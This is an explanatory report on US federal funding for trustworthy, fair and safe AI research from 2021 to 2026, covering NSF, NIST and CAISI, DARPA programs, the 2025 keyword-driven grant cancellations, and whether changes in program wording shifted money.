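When Congress made trustworthy AI a national aim in January 2021, it also authorized about $6.3 billion for AI work at three agencies over five years. In AGORA's copy of the act, the five-year totals are $4.8 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), $1.15 billion for the Energy Department and $391 million for NIST. NSF's yearly amount rises from $868 million in 2021 to $1.06 billion in 2025. Budget years in this section are fiscal years, which begin the previous October.

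Congress reserved none of the money specifically for trustworthy AI. The act required NSF to support research that would contribute to trustworthy systems and research that applied AI to science and social problems, but did not say how to divide the money between them. Trustworthy AI was the last of the Energy Department's seven research topics, after subjects such as simulation and computer hardware. NIST's authorization was the smallest of the three but the most closely tied to trustworthy AI, since it mostly concerned standards for trustworthy systems.

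### What the agencies received

The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) lists the amounts that agencies counted as AI research. The table shows them next to the authorizations, in millions of dollars.

| Agency | Authorized, 2023 | Reported, 2023 | Authorized, 2024 | Reported, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 957 | 773 | 1,005 | 603 |
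| Energy Department | 229 | 179 | 245 | 183 |
| NIST | 77 | 35 | 85 | 52 |

The Energy Department's figures leave out its nuclear weapons agency, which reported another $34 million in 2023 and $28 million in 2024. Together, the three agencies reported amounts equal to 78 percent of the authorized sums in 2023 and 63 percent in 2024. NIST, which had to define trustworthiness, reported only 45 percent of its authorized sum in 2023.

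These percentages are a rough guide to what Congress held back, because it appropriated most research money in lump sums and agencies decided afterward how much of their work counted as AI. Counts for the same year can therefore differ. A law firm's summary, published by Unmanned Systems Technology as *Sweeping Appropriations Act of 2023 Makes Investments in AI*, gives NSF's AI money for 2023 as $686 million, while the later federal report gives $773 million. NSF's budget document *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists $702 million for 2021, or 81 percent of that year's authorization.

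The gap is also poor evidence that appropriators disliked AI research or the word "trustworthy", because funding fell short for research generally, including AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update* found that 2023 appropriations for NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's main science office fell nearly $3 billion short of the levels in the CHIPS and Science Act.

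### Fairness as part of trust

NSF funded work on trust before the act passed. In 2019 it opened the Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence with Amazon, which shared the cost. Columbia Engineering's *NSF Program on Fairness in AI in Collaboration with Amazon* (2021) reproduces the call's aim, to contribute to "trustworthy AI systems that are readily accepted and deployed". In its synopsis of the program, NSF reasoned that society would accept AI on a large scale only if the systems were trustworthy, and that this depended on being able to demonstrate their fairness, transparency and explainability.

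Fairness was thus one part of trustworthiness, and trustworthiness was meant to widen the use of AI, as it had been in Trump's 2019 order. The suggested topics included bias and ways to reduce it, accountability, accessibility, and participatory design, in which the people a system affects help to design it. The list was open-ended but did not include safety or robustness.

The awards in the National Science Foundation and Amazon's program on fairness in AI closely followed its topics. The first ten recipients were named in March 2020 (Wright, *Amazon–National Science Foundation Collaboration on Fairness in AI*, 2020). The second round included projects on structural bias in hiring, fair use of AI in medicine, and criminal justice (Nextgov, *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias*, 2021). Thirteen more teams won awards in 2022, and some of their work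 aimed to make speech recognition more accessible (Amazon Science, *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon*).

The program's total cost is harder to establish. A blog post that retold a VentureBeat article, moppenheim.tv's *Amazon and National Science Foundation Partner to Grant $10M to Eliminate Bias* (2019), put the whole partnership at $10 million. That is probably too low. For the last round NSF set project budgets of $600,000 to $1 million, so 13 projects within that range would have cost at least

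13 × $600,000 = $7.8 million,

which would leave little more than $2 million for the two earlier rounds. The $10 million may have been one partner's share. NSF's own award listings don't settle the matter, because NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* warns that they show only the government's part of each budget.

### A Maryland institute and a Pentagon program

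In May 2023 NSF announced the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland. The institute was to receive $20 million over five years from NSF and NIST. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 IWG Priorities and Associated Programs/Activities* (2024), an inventory of federal research, describes TRAILS as combining participatory design, technology and AI governance, and as investigating what trust in AI looks like. Its research therefore covered public attitudes as well as the properties of AI systems.

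TRAILS belonged to a network of AI research institutes that NSF leads and other agencies help fund. Funding for the network fell from $118.5 million in 2023 to $69 million in 2024. The White House had proposed that NIST contribute $10 million to the institutes in 2024, according to NITRD, but the figure after Congress acted was $1.3 million.

DARPA funded robustness in the narrow sense through a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, or GARD. The 2019 research plan listed it as the Pentagon's work on attacks. "Deception" in the title meant a person fooling a model, for instance with a printed pattern that hides an object from a camera, whereas in the bills of 2025 and 2026 it means deception by the model. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams from 2020, and GARD researchers released public software for testing defenses against standard attacks.

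The 2025 budget supplement has no separate figure for GARD. Officials explained a planned fall of $32.8 million in DARPA's AI budget from 2024 to 2025 by citing the completion of five programs, including GARD. They also cited four of the five, again including GARD, to explain a $21 million cut in data analysis. GARD's final-year budget was probably a fraction of those two sums, which suggests millions or perhaps tens of millions of dollars.

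### What a "safe" proposal had to contain

In February 2023 NSF published the solicitation *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, which offered $20 million over two years. A learning-enabled system is one with machine-learning parts, such as a self-driving car. Each year NSF expected to make up to five awards of at most $800,000 each and up to four of at most $1.5 million each. NSF's partners on the program were Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the congressional AI fellows, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's donors.

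The Fairness call had mainly offered a list of topics. The safety solicitation told applicants what they had to prove and how. Each proposal had to contain four labeled sections, and NSF would return it without review if one was missing:

- **Components:** the learned parts of the system, and why they suit it
- **Rationale:** a plain-language account of what safety means for the whole system, and why it matters there
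- **Safety Plan:** the conditions under which the system will be safe, and a method for establishing how far it is
- **Validation:** a plan to check the claim by simulation, prototypes and work with real systems

Suppose a team wants to build a delivery robot that stops for pedestrians. It might define safety as hitting a person in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, in daylight on dry pavement. If the team relied on testing alone, it would need a great many encounters. With a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of 30,000 encounters without a collision is

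0.9999^30,000 ≈ 5 percent,

so a clean run of about that length would be needed to support the claim with the usual 95 percent confidence. The encounters would also have to be independent and typical of the stated conditions. A team would probably combine simulation with a mathematical argument, and NSF accepted both.

Under NIST's definition of "safe", a robot's maker had also been able to choose the conditions in which the robot had to be safe. NSF went further by asking for evidence from "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic) operating environments". It also had outside reviewers judge the plan, so a team that assumed dry pavement in Seattle would have had to justify that assumption.

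NSF also excluded projects that made a system safer only by raising its ordinary accuracy, which made it harder to present routine machine learning as safety research. It excluded "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries" too, even though NIST had listed security among the characteristics of trustworthy AI a month earlier. A GARD team could not have moved its project to this program without changing its subject. NSF did name "robustness" first among its examples of safety, but it used the word in a broad sense.

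Researchers in other programs would have asked different questions about the same robot. A team funded under the Fairness call might have tested whether its camera missed dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones. GARD researchers would have asked whether a patterned shirt could keep the robot from detecting its wearer. Trustworthiness covers all three problems, so a call for trustworthy AI could have funded work on any of them without necessarily requiring it.

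### Who won the safety money

NSF received enough good proposals to exceed its plan slightly. Its first awards, NSF announced, went to 11 projects and came to $10.9 million. Most concerned machines that act in the physical world:

- Princeton researchers were to build a supervisor that watches a robot's actions and intervenes when needed.
- A team from Virginia Tech and Berkeley was to stress-test power systems under rare events.
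- University of Virginia researchers were to generate unusual traffic scenarios that make self-driving software fail, and then train the software on them.

The Virginia project has "adversarial" in its title, despite the ban on research about adversaries. The word refers to the researchers playing the opponent to find potential accidents, not to anyone attacking the car.

Two of the 11 projects were mainly about AI that generates text or similar content. One, from Harvard, proposed checks and fail-safes with theoretical guarantees for systems like ChatGPT. The other, from UCLA and the University of Illinois, promised to reduce unexpected failures, "prevent bias and discrimination" and align AI with human values. Fairness, alignment and public trust all appeared in the summary of a safety grant, so program names don't clearly separate one kind of research from another.

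The rules seem to have favored fields that already worked with guarantees. Robotics and control engineers routinely prove that a machine stays within set limits, so they could fill in the four sections fairly easily. The University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory took part in two of the first awards (Mallon 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). Researchers on large language models had a harder task, since nobody could precisely define end-to-end safety for a chatbot that will discuss anything.

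Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, a quarter of the planned total, and filed it under potential risks from advanced AI. NSF's solicitation instead mentions medicine, criminal justice, finance and vehicles. It also includes two ideas from alignment research, systems "competently achieving unintended objectives" and methods for inspecting a model's internal logic, but proposals did not have to address either.

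The arrangement limited the foundations' influence on individual awards. NSF ran the peer review and chose the winners, while the foundations could observe the process and read unsigned reviews. Foundation employees could not take part in any proposal. These rules did not apply to the earlier choice of topic, where a donor's interest would matter most. The call describes the program as building on the "joint goals" of all three partners, so the foundations probably had some influence on its subject.

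### The AI Safety Institute's first $10 million

AISI began without an appropriation of its own. In January 2024, two months after its launch, Senators Cantwell, Young, Heinrich and Rounds asked Senate appropriators for $10 million in a letter published by Young's office. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) quotes the senators' understanding that NIST would spend the money on staff, testing environments and joint research.

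Congress agreed to the funding in the Commerce Department's spending bill, which became law in March. The Senate Commerce Committee welcomed "$10 million in initial funding" in *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* gives the sum more exactly as "up to $10 million", so NIST could spend less.

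The full amount would have been about a fifth of the $52 million that NIST reported for AI research that year, and about as much as NSF planned to spend annually on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The White House then asked for $43.5 million more for NIST's AI work in 2025, and for a $30 million increase at the Energy Department's nuclear nonproliferation office to begin building computing facilities for red-teaming AI systems. The requested increase for the nonproliferation office was three times AISI's first budget and would fund similar work, though the office's name mentions neither AI nor safety.

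### What share went to safety and trust

Federal agencies have reported their AI research spending in a standard form since the 2020 budget, because Trump's 2019 order on AI required consistent accounts. NITRD reports a total of $3.12 billion for 2023 and $2.98 billion for 2024, divided among 12 categories. The largest category, for projects mainly about AI, accounted for $1.79 billion in 2024. The others cover AI work in fields such as robotics, data analysis and education, and none of the 12 is for safety, trustworthiness or fairness.

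The closest category is cybersecurity and privacy, where agencies reported $79 million of AI work in 2024, or 2.7 percent of the total. This figure can't be used to measure spending on AI security because it includes general cybersecurity research that uses AI, while work on weaknesses specific to AI, such as attacks that exploit flaws in a system's goals, belongs in the main AI category.

Adding up programs by name gives a low estimate. For 2024, AISI's $10 million, the $10 million planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and an average year of TRAILS at $4 million make

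$24 million ÷ $2,978 million ≈ 0.8 percent.

The White House also announced $18 million for responsible technology, with help from philanthropies, and a $23 million program on sharing data while protecting privacy. Counting the full amount of both in a single year raises the share to about 2 percent. But this method leaves out safety work in programs with other names, such as DARPA's research on machines that adapt to events their designers didn't foresee.

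Counting entries in the inventory of federal programs gives a higher figure. Its AI chapter has about 210 entries, not counting those under the last of its nine priorities, international cooperation. Seventeen of the 210, or 8 percent, come under "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems", and 24 more come under ethical, legal and social questions. The safety entries include an autonomous Apache helicopter, protection against false GPS signals, and a committee on emerging biotechnologies, but not Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. AISI appears under ethics and under partnerships with industry, and TRAILS appears three times.

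An entry can also be a $4 million institute or one of NSF's large core programs, so 8 percent of entries may be a very different share of the dollars. If safety means roughly what it does in AI research, it probably received a few percent of the money at most. The evidence is too limited for a closer estimate, partly because agencies often reported several purposes together. The Energy Department, for example, explained one requested increase of $28.8 million by citing trustworthy AI, privacy, computational science and graduate fellowships. The reports also have no line for the intelligence agencies' research arm, which paid for some of the work on attacks.

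NITRD first put federal AI research funding for 2023 at $2.95 billion and later, in an ordinary revision, at $3.12 billion. The $173 million difference is about seven times the $24 million in programs counted by name for 2024, so a change of words that moved a few million dollars from one kind of research to another would not be visible in these totals.

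## Research money since 2025 and whether words moved it

In 2025 officials at the National Science Foundation (NSF) began searching research grants for particular words and canceling some of the grants that contained them. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 grants worth over $1 billion were canceled. That is far more money than programs such as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems involved.

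### How NSF used keywords

NSF took its search terms from a 2024 report by Republican Senator Ted Cruz, who accused the Biden administration of politicizing the agency's science. Republicans were then the Senate minority, and the list had no force until Trump signed orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in January 2025. By early February, NSF staff were screening active grants with a list that closely followed Cruz's, according to news reports cited in *Science under Threat* (2026), a study of economists. The University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* (2026) reports that NSF later confirmed the source in court. The terms included "injustice", "ally", "prejudice", "institutional", "discrimination", "historically" and "minority".

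Several of these words have uses that have nothing to do with DEI. In statistics, discrimination means telling one class of things from another, so a search for the word could find a project on unfair lending software and a project on recognizing tumors in scans. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that NSF has 10,000 active grants and 500 are on subjects the administration opposes. The search finds 90 percent of those 500, or 450 grants. It also finds 10 percent of the other 9,500, or 950 grants, because they use a listed word in another sense. The share of results that are on opposed subjects is

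450 ÷ (450 + 950) ≈ 32 percent,

so someone would have to read every grant on the list to avoid canceling the wrong ones.

Some cancellations look like mistakes of this kind, though the evidence is thin. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* describes a grant on immune cells in the retina that lost its remaining $490,000. The grant mentioned the cells' "diversity", but nobody has established that this was the reason. Casey Fiesler, a professor of information science at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant to teach people about AI. She received no explanation and suspected that the word "misinformation" in her abstract was the cause, according to Zimmer and Miller (2025).

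### How many grants ended

The large cancellations came in April 2025, after staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the White House's cost-cutting team, arrived at NSF. On April 18 the agency announced that it would end grants that did not fit its priorities, including those on DEI and misinformation. The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025) reports NSF's reason for ending the misinformation grants, which was that such research could infringe Americans' constitutionally protected speech. FABBS's *NSF Terminates Grants and Dismantles Advisory Committees* (2025) reports that NSF also sent back approved proposals that needed only a final signature. Counts of terminated grants leave out these projects because they never became grants.

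| Source of the count | Date | Grants | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE | Mid-April 2025 | 402 | $233 million in "savings" |
| Spreadsheet obtained by Nextgov/FCW | April 2025 | About 430 | About $328 million |
| NSF's own list | May 21, 2025 | Over 1,700 | Not given |

The second row comes from Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) and the third from AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). The two April sums may differ because DOGE counted only unspent money, or only the grants it classed as DEI.

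None of the three counts has a separate category for AI fairness. The closest is Nextgov/FCW's group of nearly two dozen projects, which combines disinformation research with election security, protection of computer-controlled machinery and a scholarship program. Myers (2025), in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*, counted scores of canceled grants on misinformation and related subjects. One, at the Rochester Institute of Technology, was for a tool to detect AI-faked videos and photos. NSF also withdrew two grants for GenderMag, a method for finding software features that work worse for women, although it had approved the project's latest annual report a few weeks earlier.

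The May list gives a rough upper limit on the number of AI fairness grants from NSF's computing division. About 800 of the 1,700 grants came from the education division and nearly 300 from the social science division, which leaves about 600 for computing, engineering, biology and everything else. Nearly 200 of the 1,700 were at Harvard, which the administration was punishing as a whole. The computing division's grants on AI fairness therefore numbered a few hundred at most, and probably far fewer. Grants from the education and social science divisions for research on fairness or trust would add to that.

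### What the courts restored

On June 23, 2025, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction in a lawsuit by University of California researchers, and NSF reinstated the awards it covered. Reinstatement did not undo all the damage, since NSF's *Updates on Priorities* answers questions about projects that had lost months of work and lead researchers who had since left their universities.

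On June 16, in a separate case, a court struck down the directives behind grant cancellations at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. On August 21 the Supreme Court left that part of the ruling in place but suspended the part that set aside the cancellations. Officials could no longer rely on the directives, but researchers did not automatically get their money back.

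By August 2026 several agencies had confirmed in the California case that they cut grants whose projects "expressed, or were presumed to express" viewpoints the administration disfavored. The admission matters because courts usually give agencies more freedom to choose which subjects to fund than which opinions. "Presumed" matters too, because a word in an abstract is weak evidence of what its author thinks.

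### CAISI's budget

Renaming the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 did not change its appropriation. Congress provided "up to $10 million" for the institute in fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2026, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's work on AI and again "up to" $10 million to the renamed center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. A week after the renaming, NIST's acting director told the agency's advisers that the center would stay inside NIST and work with its other AI programs (Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*).

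NIST's appropriation for AI was steady, but its work was not. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows that in 2025 the agency committed only $38 million of the $51 million it had for AI and filled the equivalent of 67 of its 81 AI positions. The administration's mass firings of new employees early that year may be part of the reason. The submission does not give separate 2025 figures for the center.

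In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. The administration's 2027 request would raise the center's budget from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 positions, two of them for senior specialists in offensive hacking. Of the new money, $11 million would pay for rapid tests of AI systems' capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations to promote AI that protects "free speech and American values". *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gave the total as $28 million.

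NIST planned to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 if it received the increase and four if it did not. But in June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Budd (2026) praised CAISI's public tests of Chinese models and asked the officials to allow publication where possible. In July CAISI's director resigned after three months, the center's second change of leadership in that time, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

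The increase had not taken effect by early December 2026. Congress had extended 2026 funding levels until December 11 (Harvard, *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11*, 2026). The Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft, would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI through 2029 (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026), but Congress had not enacted it.

### AI Forge

The 2025 AI Action Plan called for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a program on interpretability, control and robustness. That program became AI Forge, which DARPA runs with NSF and CAISI. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for applicants published in June, cites the plan's call for the program as its mandate. Officials had chosen the research problems after a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. There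 are 15 problems, five each on interpretability, control and robustness, and none has "safety" in its title.

Under interpretability, DARPA wants methods that show an operator which internal mechanisms caused a model's decision and trace why an AI agent took a series of actions. Under adversarial robustness, a term it uses in the narrow sense, it wants models that resist corrupted training data and robustness tests reliable enough for officials to certify a system.

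DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which researchers would call alignment. This part of the program is meant to show that a model's behavior stays within set limits, and to prepare for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems", in the words of NSF's announcement. The Pentagon had refused for more than a decade to adopt "meaningful human control" as a standard for weapons. The phrase was easier to accept here because a research goal puts no duty on a commander.

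The guide lists among the causes of failure goal misspecification, which the 2016 federal research plan had also named. It ends with a promise of "justified confidence", the phrase the National Security Commission on AI had preferred over "trust". DARPA also kept the older vocabulary elsewhere. In its general call of November 2025, its information office still sought trustworthy and explainable systems, according to Granted AI's *Every DARPA AI Program You Can Apply To in 2026*.

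DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes projects of up to a year that cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards a year. The nonprofit Riverside Research administers the program. In the first round it capped budgets at $1.5 million, not counting cloud computing, and allowed each university one proposal on one problem. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the program's website, lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects. If DARPA made five awards a year at the first round's cap, it would spend

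5 × $1.5 million = $7.5 million,

which is less than the $10 million a year that NSF planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The Action Plan therefore did lead to a program with its own vocabulary, but a small one that took about a year to reach a call for proposals.

### Words against money

The table sorts the cases since 2018 by whether officials changed the words for a program's aim and whether its money changed. Two counts of NSF's AI spending in 2023, $686 million and $773 million, differ by 13 percent, so the table treats funding changes of 13 percent or less as no change. It leaves out texts that governed no research money, such as the weapons directive and the memoranda on agencies' own AI. It also leaves out the 2020 initiative act because the act reserved no money for trustworthy AI.

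| | Money changed | Money stayed about the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Words changed** | Fairness in AI program, 2019 (new); Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 (new); TRAILS institute, 2023 (new); AI Safety Institute, 2024 (first $10 million); NSF terminations, 2025 (over $1 billion cut); AI Forge, 2026 (new, no active projects listed) | AI Safety Institute renamed CAISI, 2025; NIH awards stripped of DEI language, 2025; NSF's AI research relabeled "Super Intelligence", 2026 |
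| **Words stayed the same** | AI research institutes, 2023 to 2024 (down 42 percent); DARPA's GARD program (ended on completion); CAISI, 2027 request (up $16 million, not enacted); NIST's quantum and biotechnology research, 2027 request (down by about a third, not enacted) | NSF's AI research, 2021 to 2023 ($702 million to $773 million) |

Money changed in six of the nine cases where the words changed, and in four of the five where they did not. The table gives no sign that changing the words makes a change in money more likely. It cannot rule out an effect, though, because the cases are few and programs that keep both their name and their budget are rarely written about. A complete count would have many more cases in the bottom right cell.

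Five of the six cases in the first cell are also poor evidence that wording affects funding, because they are new programs, which have to be named and funded at about the same time. The officials who wanted research on fairness in 2019 or on adversarial robustness in 2026 chose the words and the amounts together, so the words may only have reflected what they wanted.

The cases in the top right cell are more useful because the work existed before the words changed. New labels alone did not add or remove money in these cases. CAISI kept its $10 million. NSF says on its *Super Intelligence* page that it invests "over $700 million each year", close to its 2021 figure, and the page's link for finding "SI" grants still searches for "artificial intelligence".

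The 2025 terminations are the only case in which words directly helped decide who lost money, but the administration had decided what it opposed before anyone ran a search. The words affected the outcome separately only when a search flagged the wrong grant, as may have happened with the immune cells, or missed a grant on an opposed subject because its author had used other terms.

### Other explanations for the money

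Party control fits the terminations well. A new president ordered agencies to end DEI programs, and a senator of his party had supplied the list. It fits the other cases less well. NSF opened its fairness program in 2019, during Trump's first term. Congress gave the AI institute the same sum under both Democratic and Republican Senates, and a Republican senator defended the center's public reports. A party's view of an office's name is therefore a weak guide to how much it will spend there. The President's own priorities explain more than his party's, since they changed between his two terms.

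Smaller total budgets explain several of the falls. The AI research institutes lost funding in 2024, when NSF's reported AI spending also fell by 22 percent. In 2025 NSF's total funding shrank, so a researcher who had written about fairness faced a smaller total as well as a smaller share. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* puts the drop at 25 percent. The President's request for 2027 would cut NSF by 54 percent, while a House committee approved $7 billion, $1.5 billion less than in 2026, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026).

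But totals cannot explain the request for CAISI. The same document would cut NIST by 28 percent, excluding projects that members of Congress had added for their own districts. AI research is the only program in it with an increase. Funding would fall by 32 percent for quantum research and 35 percent for biotechnology. The administration describes both as priorities, and it had not changed the words it used for either.

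Demand for national security explains the increases best. Most of CAISI's extra money would go to testing for threats, and AI Forge is a defense program. The demand also predates the new vocabulary, since the AI Safety Institute was already running such tests in 2024. An official could argue that dropping "safety" made the increase possible by letting an administration that disliked the word fund the same tests. That is plausible, but the budget papers neither support nor contradict it. They justify the increase by "rapidly expanding demands" for testing and by competition with China.

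### Did researchers change their words?

The best direct evidence that researchers described the same work in new terms comes from medicine. In March 2025 NIH sorted its awards by the role DEI played in them. Awards that did not support DEI activities could continue if researchers removed the "DEI language". *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) examines how these edits affected government statistics. Projects kept their money, but some disappeared from the count of minority health research because that count depends on the wording of award descriptions. The statistics therefore showed a larger cut than actually occurred.

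The same fault could affect any count of federal research on AI fairness. Researchers testing whether a scanner misses more tumors in Black patients could describe their project as a study of "reliability across patient populations". The data, methods and staff would be the same, but a search for "fairness" would no longer find the project. To detect this, someone would have to compare each award's abstracts from before and after 2025 and check whether the data and methods changed along with the words.

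Studies of researchers point to changes in research as well as in wording. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* reports that some scientists changed the direction of their work to keep supporting students. Private foundations could not replace the lost grants, and one, the Spencer Foundation, received five times as many proposals as before. *Science under Threat* tests whether economists at universities that depend heavily on federal money used flagged words less than their colleagues elsewhere. It also finds that economists in the United States published less relative to those in Britain after 2025, but the estimate is too imprecise to show much.

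How easily an AI team can relabel its work depends on the subject. A group that studied altered images for GARD could propose nearly the same experiments to AI Forge, which explicitly requests work on adversarial robustness. Organizers also advertised AI Forge on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. People there could relabel their alignment or safety work as control. Fairness researchers have no equivalent label. Some could present bias as a kind of unreliability, but a team that works with tenants to change how landlords use screening software would have to change the project itself.

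Since 2025, screening has made word choice in grant applications more important. In December 2025 NIH introduced software that scans applications for certain terms, reportedly at least 235 by June 2026. A class action filed in September 2026 alleges that officials built the software from words that appeared often in grants they had canceled. If so, it would repeat any mistakes in those cancellations. The word "diversity" might now draw attention to an application from a biologist who had never written about social policy, and she could sensibly replace it with "variety" without changing the experiment.
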